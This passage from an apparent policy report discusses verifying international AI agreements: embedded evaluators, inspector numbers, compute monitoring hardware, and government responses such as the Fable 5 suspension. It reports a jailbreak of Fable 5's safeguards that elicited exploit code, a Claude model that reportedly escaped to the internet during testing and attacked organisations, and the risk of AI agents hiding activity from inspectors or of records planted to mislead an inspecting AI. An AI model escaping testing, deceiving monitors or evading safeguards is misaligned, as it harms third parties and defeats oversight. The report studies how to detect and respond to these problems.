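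In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised assessors the same level of access as employees. Mowshowitz argues that the agreements fall short of that promise, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce will be able to examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can share its findings on that model only with OpenAI and an oversight committee. Foreign governments would therefore learn nothing from those findings about models in internal use, the stage of development they find hardest to observe.

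Anthropic's terms are more generous, but *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, is too close to the people it checks and has only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a building with some of them. These ties don't make its findings wrong, and METR has published criticism of Anthropic, but a government wouldn't rely on a similar arrangement to verify a rival country's claims.

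Both companies' arrangements are voluntary and private. Neither gives a government the right to enter, choose the inspectors or see an unredacted report. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded assessors should see or how they should report it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if assessors lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

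The private arrangements show how quickly resident inspection can begin. OpenAI signed with its assessors 65 days after Altman's promise, about one release interval. Reporting is slower, as Apollo Research's four-month project will last nearly two intervals, and even the quarterly reports that Charnock and colleagues recommend could arrive after a company had replaced the model they described. Resident inspectors under a treaty should therefore be able to send both governments a short warning within days and the full report later.

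### Using AI to read the records

Whole-lab inspection would give inspectors far more records than they could read. Suppose a laboratory runs 100,000 computing jobs a month and an inspector needs 15 minutes to review each one. Reviewing them all would take 25,000 hours a month, the work of almost 190 people. A random sample would work well only if violations were common. If ten of the 100,000 jobs broke the rules, inspectors would have to review more than 20,000 to have a 90% chance of finding at least one, which the IAEA treats as a high probability of detection.

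Choussat and Khoja suggest having AI agents search the records and pass suspicious items to people. If an AI flagged 90% of the forbidden jobs and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, inspectors would have about 1,000 jobs to review, which would take two people a month. These error rates are illustrative, and real ones could be worse. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research had so much material that they left substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

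Inspectors would also have to trust the records. METR's discovery at Anthropic showed that a monitoring system can miss activity because of one wrong setting, without anyone lying. An AI that searched only what the system had captured would miss the same activity. Inspectors could compare the records with separate measurements of chip use and investigate any large gap.

Choussat and Khoja would let inspectors use either the company's own AI agents or outside ones. The company could train its agents to ignore certain projects, so an open-weight model that both governments had examined would be safer. It would run on a machine with no outside connection so that it couldn't leak secrets. But open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, so the company's agents might be able to hide things from the inspectors' model. The records could also contain text written to mislead the inspectors'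 model.

Inspectors can measure some of these weaknesses. Each month, they could add 100 made-up violations to a copy of the records, without telling the company which entries were fake, and count how many the AI found. If it missed 30, inspectors would know not to treat an empty list of suspicious jobs as proof of compliance. The test would be less informative about tricks the inspectors hadn't thought of. They should also read a random sample of the records the AI didn't flag.

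### How many inspectors would it take?

The following estimate covers ten laboratories and fifty data centres. It assumes that:

- an inspector works 200 days, or 1,600 hours, a year after leave and training
- each laboratory has 20 inspectors present on each of 250 working days
- each data centre has two inspectors present at all times
- every four inspectors need one analyst, interpreter or manager to support them

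Keeping one inspector present around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, which is the work of about 5.5 people. Fifty data centres with two inspectors present at all times would therefore need about 550 inspectors. Each laboratory would need 25 inspectors to have 20 present every working day, so ten laboratories would need 250. With 200 support staff, the total is about 1,000 people.

Most of those people would be guarding data centres, so the table shows two ways to cover these sites with fewer people. In the last row, teams of four visit each data centre monthly, and each visit takes five days, including travel.

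| Arrangement at data centres | Laboratory inspectors | Data-centre inspectors | Support staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two residents at all times | 250 | 550 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Two residents on working days | 250 | 125 | 94 | 469 |
| Monthly visits | 250 | 60 | 78 | 388 |

The arrangements that use fewer inspectors would need cameras or other equipment to cover the hours when no inspector was present. The number of people needed at each laboratory is the least certain assumption. METR has six people at Anthropic, but a whole-lab inspection would cover much more. If each laboratory had 40 inspectors present instead of 20, every total would rise by about 310.

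Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. At $300,000 a person, the largest version would cost $300 million a year. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, a combined average of at least $400 million a year.

Finding qualified people would be harder, because few organisations can do this work and the laboratories want to hire the same experts. An inspectorate that recruited and trained 20 people a month would need just over four years to reach 1,000, long enough for one developer to release about 23 flagship models. It could instead begin with six inspectors at each laboratory and 15 support staff, whom it could recruit and train in about four months. It could then add data centres in order of size.

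## Monitoring the computing power used for AI

Resident inspectors are costly because someone has to be in the building at all hours, and meters and cameras could do much of the monitoring. A power meter works the same way whichever model the chips are training, so the work doesn't start again with every new model, as it does for testers. Once the meter is in place, a government can check compute every day and may notice a large training run weeks before there is a finished model to test.

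Compute is also easier to observe than code or data. An employee can carry code out on a memory stick, but the chips for a frontier training run come from only a few companies and use as much electricity as a town.

### How much warning a training run gives

The length of a training run depends on its size and on the hardware:

duration = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

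Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum speed that goes into useful work. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and runs at 40% utilisation, 100,000 chips take about 29 days to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 10,000 such chips about three days.

If a data centre reports at fixed intervals, a run that starts just after one report does not show up until the next. The verifier then needs time to analyse the data. The table shows how far a run would get, in the worst case, before the verifier found out about it.

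| Size of run | Chips | Duration | Reports | Analysis | Progress when the verifier finds out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 100,000 | 29 days | Monthly | 3 days | Finished 4 days earlier |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 100,000 | 29 days | Weekly | 3 days | 35% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 10,000 | 2.9 days | Weekly | 3 days | Finished 7 days earlier |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 10,000 | 2.9 days | Daily | 6 hours | 43% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 100,000 | 7 hours | Daily | 6 hours | Finished 23 hours earlier |
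| 10²⁴ FLOP | 100,000 | 7 hours | Hourly | 1 hour | 29% |

Weekly reports would therefore be frequent enough for a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, unless a developer used many more than 100,000 chips. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would require hourly reports from the largest data centres, and software would have to analyse them.

A training run that has used 35% of a computing limit hasn't broken it yet. An agreement should therefore require developers to declare the planned size of each large run before it starts. A large undeclared run would then be a violation from its first day, so the verifier would not have to wait for it to pass the limit.

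The same formula gives the smallest group of chips worth monitoring. It takes about 8,000 chips to complete 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, but only about 80 to complete 10²⁴. A lower threshold therefore means monitoring smaller groups, which is one reason the draft superintelligence agreement covers clusters of as few as 16 chips.

### Counting chips from the factory to the data centre

The simplest form of monitoring is a register. Owners list their chips and where they keep them, and update the list whenever they sell or move any. Inspectors then confirm that the chips are there. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests following random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction.

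Random sampling works well for detecting missing chips. If an owner has secretly moved 1% of its chips, inspectors who check 300 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, whether the owner has 100,000 chips or a million. But 1% of a million is 10,000 chips, enough for a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in three days. To have the same chance of detecting that 0.1% were missing, inspectors would need to check about 3,000.

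A chip register shows where the chips are and who owns them, but not what they are used for. It would tell a foreign government where a company's data centres are and what chips it has bought, which are commercial secrets, though less sensitive than model designs. Military sites would be harder to include.

Scher and Thiergart see no major technical obstacle to a chip register and think governments could set one up in under a year. They prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres, because a developer can spread one run over many sites but still needs chips from a small number of factories. Both the United States and China would have to open their chip makers' production records, or either could build an unregistered supply. Chips sold before the register existed are another gap. Inspectors could trace some of them through sales records, but ordinary serial numbers are easy to copy.

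### Finding undeclared sites

Governments can search satellite photographs for signs of hidden data centres, such as construction sites, cooling equipment and new power lines. Infrared cameras can help too, since a data centre whose chips run around the clock may stay at nearly the same temperature all day. Analysts can also look for unexplained demand on the electricity grid, because a site with 100,000 H100 chips needs roughly 100 megawatts.

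None of this shows what the computers are for. Scher and Thiergart think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others, and that AI data centres may even be mistaken for other industrial buildings. A search of every site above one megawatt would cover thousands or tens of thousands of data centres. Intelligence agencies already have the equipment, so a search could begin within a year, but someone would then have to investigate the suspected sites.

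*Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats satellite images as a supplement because a determined state could build data centres underground or underwater. Hiding a site that way still risks exposure, since few companies know how to build underwater data centres and their employees could reveal the project. IFP wants US intelligence agencies to combine satellite images with intercepted communications, human sources and information about chip sales. It compares this to how the agencies track nuclear material to support the IAEA.

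Satellites are much better at showing whether a site has shut down than what it does while running. An idle data centre gives off little heat, so an owner can't make a site that is using 100 megawatts look idle.

### Metering power

At a declared site, the operator submits a list of jobs, and the verifier estimates how much electricity they should have used. Meters in the building record how much the chips used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists three signs of hidden work: the declared jobs seem unnecessarily slow, the chips use more power than those jobs need, or the detailed pattern of power use doesn't match them.

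Metering is one of the least intrusive ways to monitor chip use because it reveals when a developer is busy, and perhaps whether it is training or serving customers, but not the developer's data or model.

The weakness of power metering is measurement error. Lucid Computing, a start-up that builds verification technology, is aiming for an error of no more than 10% when it converts power readings into computing work. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, that error could hide the work of 10,000, enough for a 10²⁴ FLOP run every three days. Those chips would need 289 days for a 10²⁶ FLOP run, longer than four release intervals. Metering at this accuracy would therefore be useful for a high limit at a single site but not for a low one. To keep hidden work at one such site below 10²⁴ FLOP in 65 days, the error would have to be under 0.5%.

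More sensors would reduce the error. But using one for every AI chip would mean making and installing millions of them. One per server rack would be cheaper but less precise.

Inspectors might also be able to identify the type of work from its pattern of power use. Scher and Thiergart propose letting inspectors see the code for some harmless jobs and record the power and network patterns they produce. Software could then look for the same patterns in jobs whose code the inspectors can't see. They think this could work within two years, perhaps even against a capable government. An operator could try to disguise a training run by adding pointless calculations. Even if the software were accurate, it could only separate broad categories such as training and inference (running a finished model), so it couldn't distinguish training a medical model from training one to hack.

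### Recording network traffic

Network taps copy the data that passes through a cable. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, explains that operators can add them at different levels of an existing data centre. A tap on the outside connection is easier to fit but misses the data that machines inside send one another. Taps between servers or individual chips record more. The fastest connections are often proprietary or built into the same package as the chips, so tapping all of them would require new hardware. An operator that encrypts the traffic also has to share the keys.

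The recordings can contain customers' questions, training data and even the model itself, so a foreign inspector can't simply read them. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a way around this:

1. Taps record the traffic, and the operator stores the recordings on site.
2. The verifier receives only a signed hash of each recording, which would expose any later change.
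3. Some time afterwards, the verifier picks a few recordings at random.
4. The operator loads them into a sealed computer system with no outside connection, which checks them against the hashes and the declared work.
5. Only an answer in a format agreed in advance leaves the room.

Neither side would have to trust the other's chips, because devices from different suppliers would calculate the same hashes and a mismatch would reveal tampering. Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to be deployable in weeks or months, but nobody has built the whole system.

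*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a narrower design, in which a "Secure Gateway Device" records everything that enters or leaves a cluster of chips. The recordings provide raw evidence for later checks, but the design does not address undeclared chips.

Measuring the volume of traffic is simpler than analysing its contents. It could help enforce the connection limits that Scher and Thiergart suggest for data centres that may run models but not train them. An update to a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, contains a terabyte of data and would take about 28 hours to send through a link limited to 10 megabytes a second. Ordinary training over that link would be too slow to be practical. But developers are finding ways to train with fewer and smaller updates, so the limit would need regular review.

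### Signed reports from chips

AI chips could in principle record evidence of how they are used. A chip with "secure boot" runs only approved system software. If it also holds a private key that its owner can't read, it can sign a certificate confirming which code and data produced a model, or which model produced an answer. These certificates could show more than any outside sensor, without revealing the code or data to the verifier.

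The same key could help locate the chip. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within five milliseconds means the chip is no more than 750 kilometres away. Replies to several servers narrow the area. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. But an owner who extracts the key can have another computer answer in the chip's place.

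Early versions exist. Nvidia sells chips with "Confidential Computing", a form of the trusted execution environment described earlier, and Huawei and Google have built or announced their own. AISI has used the technology to trial confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that works on private data analysis.

Security is the main problem. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in technologies of this type made by Intel and AMD. The owner of an AI chip can also take it apart, and a government may be able to pressure the manufacturer. Software updates can't repair most hardware flaws. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, so governments are unlikely to solve the problem quickly by buying new chips.

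A compromise is to fit a separate secure processor next to each existing chip, inside a case that reveals tampering. The processor can be slow and simple, which makes it easier to protect. If it also controls the chip's connections, it can block forbidden work as well as report it. But both governments would have to trust the processor's design and the factory that made it.

### Rerunning a sample of declared work

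Power readings and network records are more useful if the verifier can also check the operator's account of what the chips were doing. The operator saves the inputs, code and results of each job, and the verifier reruns short, randomly chosen segments of these jobs on secure machines. If the new results match the saved ones closely enough, the operator probably described the work correctly.

Checking even a large data centre requires rerunning only a small sample of its declared work. If 1% of the declared segments are false, rerunning 300 chosen at random gives a 95% chance of catching at least one. A data centre with 100,000 chips performs 2.4 million chip-hours of work a day. If each segment took one chip-hour, 13 chips could rerun the sample in a day. Real segments of a large training run would need more chips, because thousands of chips work together on each step.

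The machines that rerun the work need access to the model, code and data, so they need at least as much protection as the original data centre. One proposal is a small cluster in which the verifier guards the machines, while the operator guards the room and controls what leaves it.

One technical obstacle is that a dishonest operator might pass the test with invented records of work its chips never did, and researchers haven't fully solved how to detect such records. Another is that honest results can fail to match because of a hardware fault or small differences in how chips round numbers. Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of jobs a day. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000, every million jobs would produce 100 false alarms. The two governments would need an agreed way to resolve these, or each would soon accuse the other of cheating.

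Rerunning also checks only declared work. To show that a data centre did nothing else, the verifier has to combine rerunning with power meters, network taps or evidence that the chips' memory held nothing secret.

### The Amodo and Lucid Computing pilots

The most detailed recent results concern memory. A developer could hide part of a forbidden model on a machine and return to it between checks. To prevent this, the verifier can have the operator overwrite all the machine's memory at once. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes how the operator can prove this was done. The verifier sends a short code, from which the machine calculates enough numbers to fill its memory. The verifier then asks for the numbers at random locations. The machine must reply faster than it could recalculate them, so it can answer reliably only if it has stored them, which leaves no room for anything else.

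In its first demonstration, the program wiped more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of working memory on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. Amodo then tried the method on a server with Nvidia H200 chips. A simple version would have needed about 61 hours to fill 130 gigabytes, because the machine has to calculate some 2,000 numbers for each one it keeps. Dividing the memory into small sections made this much faster. Scaling up from those tests, Amodo estimates that wiping one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes.

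That estimate leaves out disks. Filling a one-terabyte disk took about an hour and 35 minutes, because its writing speed fell far below the advertised rate after the first 12 gigabytes. Filling the 15 terabytes of disk space in a GB200 system could take more than a day. A daily wipe would take 3% of the machine's time without disks and all of it with them. Amodo plans to test wiping disks in parallel, and data centres could also keep disks outside the monitored machines.

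Amodo Design is also building a pilot that combines network taps with rerunning work on a rack of H200s. It has not yet published results from the complete system.

Lucid Computing's pilot puts more emphasis on trying to break the system. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes fitting equipment to two servers with eight H100s each, inside a government-funded research institute. The equipment will check where the chips are, how the institute uses them and which model they have loaded. A small processor starts before the rest of the server, confirms that nobody has altered its basic software and signs the power readings. A special network card limits and measures traffic. Another machine compares all this with a signed list of jobs and issues a receipt.

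The institute will try to fake power readings, move chips, send hidden traffic and tamper with the equipment. Lucid won't see the test plan beforehand, and the partners have agreed to publish the results even if the system fails. Both conditions matter because Lucid has a commercial interest in the system's success. The project is due to last 18 months, long enough for one developer to release about eight flagship models.

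Lucid Computing acknowledges that 16 chips are not a frontier cluster and that nobody has solved how to scale the system to 100,000. It also cites a progress report in which Amodo found good progress on the algorithms for rerunning work but little on turning them into a secure system. Amodo rated the installation of taps, physical audits and the security of the rerunning machines as not on track. Adversarial testing of rerunning had not started.

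Researchers can also apply to use a Lucid test site in Sunnyvale, California, for free if they publish their findings. According to Lucid Computing's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide*, the site has one equipment cabinet so far and may not get AI chips.

### How long each component would take

The most detailed published estimates come from Scher and Thiergart in November 2024. The last column assumes that one developer releases a new flagship every 65 days.

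| Component | Estimated set-up time | Flagship releases in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and data centres | Under 1 year | Up to 5 |
| Satellite and infrared search | Under 1 year | Up to 5 |
| Recognising work from power and network patterns | Under 2 years | Up to 11 |
| Secure identity for each chip | 1 to 3 years | 5 to 16 |
| Secure processor fitted to existing chips | 1 to 3 years | 5 to 16 |
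| Location checks by response time | 2 to 4 years | 11 to 22 |
| New chips with stronger security | 2 to 5 years | 11 to 28 |

Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of these figures and call their assumptions very optimistic. They assume governments would act as urgently as the United States did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Two years after they published the estimates, recognising computing work from patterns in power use is still at the pilot stage. No government has yet made such an effort, so this doesn't prove the estimate wrong.

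*Verifying International Agreements on AI* compares the readiness of six layers of verification. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work could begin first. The three technical layers are security features in chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. Each could probably be evaded until researchers make substantial progress. The study recommends building pilots and having expert attackers test them before mass production starts. Skipping these tests would save time, but governments could then install millions of devices with the same flaw.

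The shortage of people is as serious as the technical problems. IFP reported in August 2026 that, even on some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide worked on technical AI verification. A multi-day workshop drew about 40 people, including some from companies and think tanks, according to *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*. Scher and Thiergart rate a component's feasibility as "medium" if fewer than 200 experts could probably develop it in a year. A component that needed the full 200 person-years would take all 50 people four years to build.

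### The Institute for Progress proposals

IFP wants the United States to create an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by CAISI and industry. The consortium would decide which claims governments most need to check, set deadlines and pay for the research. No organisation is currently responsible for having the technology ready in time.

The consortium would first give researchers access to hardware. An advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack can cost more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions. By comparison, funders granted $4.1 million in 2024 for research on secure processors that could sit beside AI chips.

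IFP also proposes prizes for well-defined problems, such as identifying a computing job from its power readings. In a larger competition, teams would receive small clusters, sign mock agreements and win money for cheating without being caught or for proving that another team had cheated. The competition would test whole systems against people with a reason to defeat them, work that Amodo's progress report found most neglected.

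The consortium would then build a complete data centre whose work outsiders could verify. Separately, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would develop prototypes and the National Science Foundation would fund the underlying science. DARPA did similar work in Project Vela, which developed ways to detect nuclear tests.

These proposals could shorten set-up time considerably because several teams could work in parallel. However, the United States would lead most of the work, and China is unlikely to install American devices in its data centres without being able to inspect their designs and manufacture. IFP does recommend using the US-China dialogue to prepare verification measures together. Starting that cooperation during the design stage would probably save more time than asking China to approve a finished system.

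### What compute limits miss

Every compute threshold becomes less useful as training gets cheaper. Besides the threefold yearly fall in the computation needed for a given capability, Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that hardware delivers 1.3 times as much computation per dollar each year. Together, these trends cut the cost of reaching the same capability almost fourfold a year.

If the computing power needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in just over four years. The smallest group of chips able to produce it in a year would shrink from about 8,000 to about 80, and a data centre with 10,000 chips would need about three days instead of 289. A monitoring system designed for today's threshold would then be too slow and would overlook too many sites, even if every device worked perfectly.

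Large developers also benefit from cheaper training, so the companies with the most chips may continue to have the strongest models. Monitoring the largest clusters could therefore be enough for years if governments only want to watch the most capable models at any given time. But to stop anyone from reaching a particular dangerous capability, governments have to keep lowering the computing threshold for monitoring.

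Splitting a training run across several data centres makes monitoring harder still. A developer could replace one data centre of 100,000 H100s with 20 of 5,000 each. Scher and Thiergart say that even if this raised the cost by 30%, a government determined to break an agreement could easily afford it.

A limit on pre-training compute misses the gains from fine-tuning and from letting a model work for longer, which made a big difference in AISI's hacking tests. Governments could also count the compute used to run models, but the limit would then apply to ordinary services with millions of customers. Neither approach would cover small models, since some already run on a laptop.

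Cankaya argues that even accurate totals are of little help in checking compliance with the rules governments are likely to want, such as allowing only tested models to run. Cankaya's proposed system would therefore record enough to identify every calculation a model makes. Verifiers could then check many different rules, and the rules could change without new equipment. But the system would also create a detailed record of everything a company's AI did, which would be valuable to a hacker or hostile inspector and much less safe to share than a simple total.

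Compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, but it works better as an early warning. A verifier who learns of a very large training run knows where to look, and testers or inspectors can then find out whether the model is dangerous. The evidence falls well short of justifying an agreement that treats every model below the compute threshold as safe.

### Whether access can replace missing technology

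Governments could either accept more intrusive checks now or postpone an agreement until the missing technology is ready.

Scher and Thiergart argue that greater access can often substitute for technology. For example, if governments can't identify a computing job from its power use, inspectors can read its code. On this view, many agreements can be verified even at short notice if the political will exists.

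IFP agrees that a reliable international agreement today would probably depend on large-scale inspections or on shutting down data centres, but sees this as a reason to develop better tools first. It warns that without such tools, "pacing" AI could become a euphemism for pausing it. Companies would lose valuable uses of their chips because nobody could distinguish those uses from dangerous ones.

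Blunt rules are easier to verify with current technology. Satellites and power meters can confirm that a data centre is off, but not that it is serving customers without also training a new model. A government that wants to ban only training has to let inspectors see much more or wait for better devices.

Monitoring gets harder the longer it is delayed, because every year more chips leave the factory without secure identities and more data centres open without space for taps or meters. A paper on how to halt dangerous AI development, quoted by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, argues that international tracking of hardware should begin soon because it will only get harder. Harack and colleagues also expect early research to make later agreements cheaper and less of a security risk.

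Governments can take a different approach to each mechanism. Within a year, they could begin a chip register and install ordinary power meters at the largest sites, without giving foreign inspectors access to any code. They could also require new data centres to leave room for taps and secure processors, which should cost much less than rebuilding the centres later. The harder decision is whether to let inspectors read code and training records in the meantime. A government that expects dangerous automated research within two years can't rely on devices that may take five, but one that expects to have longer can more easily justify keeping the code and records secret while the pilots continue.

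## Responding in time when a check fails

Detecting a forbidden training run achieves little if the developer can finish the run and copy the model before anyone intervenes. The time a government has to respond depends on what went wrong. A company can cut off access to a closed model at any time, although that won't recover data the model has already helped someone steal. Internal use is harder to reverse, because the model may have helped design its successor within weeks. After an open-weight release, the developer can't cut off access to the copies people have downloaded.

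A response has four steps: someone reports a problem, testers or inspectors confirm it, a government decides what to do, and the developer carries out the order. Existing rules and recent cases suggest how long each step can take.

| Step | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | EU Code of Practice, serious cybersecurity breach | Up to 5 days |
| Confirming | British and American tests of Kimi K3 | 7 days |
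| Deciding | Developer's time to answer the European Commission's findings before a fine | At least 21 days |
| Acting | US order to suspend Fable 5 | 90 minutes |

A response with these durations would take about 33 days, half the usual release interval. Deciding takes up most of that time.

### Reporting deadlines

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. California's SB 53 is already in force, and AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces its text. The EU deadlines come from the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of the voluntary code described earlier.

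| Rules | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York and California | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| EU Code | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days |
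| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

California requires developers to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York's 72-hour deadline can start running earlier, once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so a company can't wait until it finishes investigating to report.

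The two states define a critical safety incident in the same narrow way. Stolen model parameters or a loss of control count only if they lead to death or injury. Other harm counts if it results from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring counts only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face breach doesn't appear to have injured anyone, so OpenAI could argue that neither law would have required a report. The EU Code would probably treat the incident as a serious cybersecurity breach.

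Even the EU's five-day period begins only when a developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI learned this days after Hugging Face noticed the intrusion.

Neither New York nor California has to warn other countries. New York's law lets officials pass reports to other government bodies, while California's lists only state and federal recipients. An international agreement would need to require governments to forward a short warning, perhaps within 24 hours, through a channel such as the one the United States and China have set up for AI incidents.

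### The Fable 5 directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. The US government then learned that Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, Anthropic received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The law firm HSF Kramer says the Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

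On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. The government had stopped the models within hours, but took 18 days to lift its order.

A government can therefore act much faster than the release interval when the developer is within its jurisdiction and willing to comply. Executive Order 14409 had created only a voluntary review, so US officials used existing export-control powers, which HSF Kramer says no government had previously used to restrict foreign access to a frontier model.

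The evidence for the order was much weaker. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern and officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit.

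Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but other testers could check it easily. If it is right, suspending Fable 5 did little to stop attackers, who could have used another model. Officials might still have worried that the same technique would unlock something worse, but they could have addressed this by running the comparison with weaker models during the first day or two of a short suspension.

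The suspension led to a new safety filter, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to the process. It wants governments to be able to block unsafe releases under a law with clear procedures and technical evidence. It also argued that no developer can prevent every bypass, so applying the same standard to all companies would stop nearly all new releases. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued over its loss of access.

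Informal pressure gives companies even less to challenge. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would initially offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted, according to the risk-analysis firm RANE. OpenAI said this should not become the long-term default.

Allies had no say in the Fable 5 decision. UK AISI had helped test the model's safeguards before launch, yet British users lost access along with everyone else. The directive's wording would also have barred AISI's British staff from retesting the model, just when an independent second opinion would have been most useful. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says the case showed that allies can lose a frontier model overnight. European leaders met Trump and Anthropic's Dario Amodei at a G7 summit that month but did not discuss the directive.

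An agreement could reduce these problems by exempting partner institutes' testers from any suspension and requiring that they receive the evidence at the same time as the developer does. Governments would still have to plan for losing a model their companies depend on.

### Europe's slower procedure

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, according to its announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach 12 days earlier. That summer, Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

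By 26 August the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, which it did not name (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). In mid-October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over some documents, but the Commission's AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission wanted more detail about the breaches, including whether they had affected organisations in the EU.

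The Commission had not opened a formal investigation by 6 December. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that one could begin that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. By then, 138 days had passed since OpenAI's disclosure, and Anthropic had released two more flagship models.

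This comparison makes Europe look slower than its law requires. The American order concerned a model on sale, whereas the European Commission was investigating breaches that had already ended. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is initial evidence that the developer has broken the AI Act and an urgent risk of serious damage. The 21-day minimum for a developer's reply applies to findings that could lead to a fine, not to these emergency measures. Nobody yet knows how quickly the Commission would use them.

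The European procedure gives developers more protection. They can see the documents behind the Commission's preliminary findings, with confidential parts removed, and reply in writing. The Commission can demand as much access to a model as the developer's own employees have, so it doesn't have to rely on a demonstration by another company.

However, the AI Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers breaches during internal testing. The Commission could fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales or keep its model out of Europe, but could not directly stop an American company from using the model in the United States. It also has few specialists, with 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff working on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

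Governments could combine American speed with European safeguards by letting a regulator suspend a model immediately for up to seven days. The regulator would have to give the developer written evidence within 48 hours and hear the developer's reply before extending the suspension.

### When no one can order a halt

The US government could not have expected a Chinese company to obey the same order. No international body can halt a frontier model either, so an agreement would have to rely on pressure between governments or on promises they made in advance.

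| Route | Time | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Referral to the UN Security Council | 15 months in Iran's case | Any of the five permanent members |
| Sanctions written into an agreement | Up to 65 days under the Iran deal | No permanent member acting alone, unless it made the complaint |
| Automatic steps agreed in advance | About 4 days in the example below | The developer's home government, by breaking its promise |

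The Security Council can act quickly when its permanent members agree. It imposed sanctions on Iraq four days after the invasion of Kuwait in August 1990. It was much slower to act on Iran's nuclear programme, first imposing sanctions in December 2006, 15 months after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. A developer would release about seven flagship models in that time. The United States and China, which have the strongest models, can also each veto action against themselves, so referring either country to the Council would be of little use.

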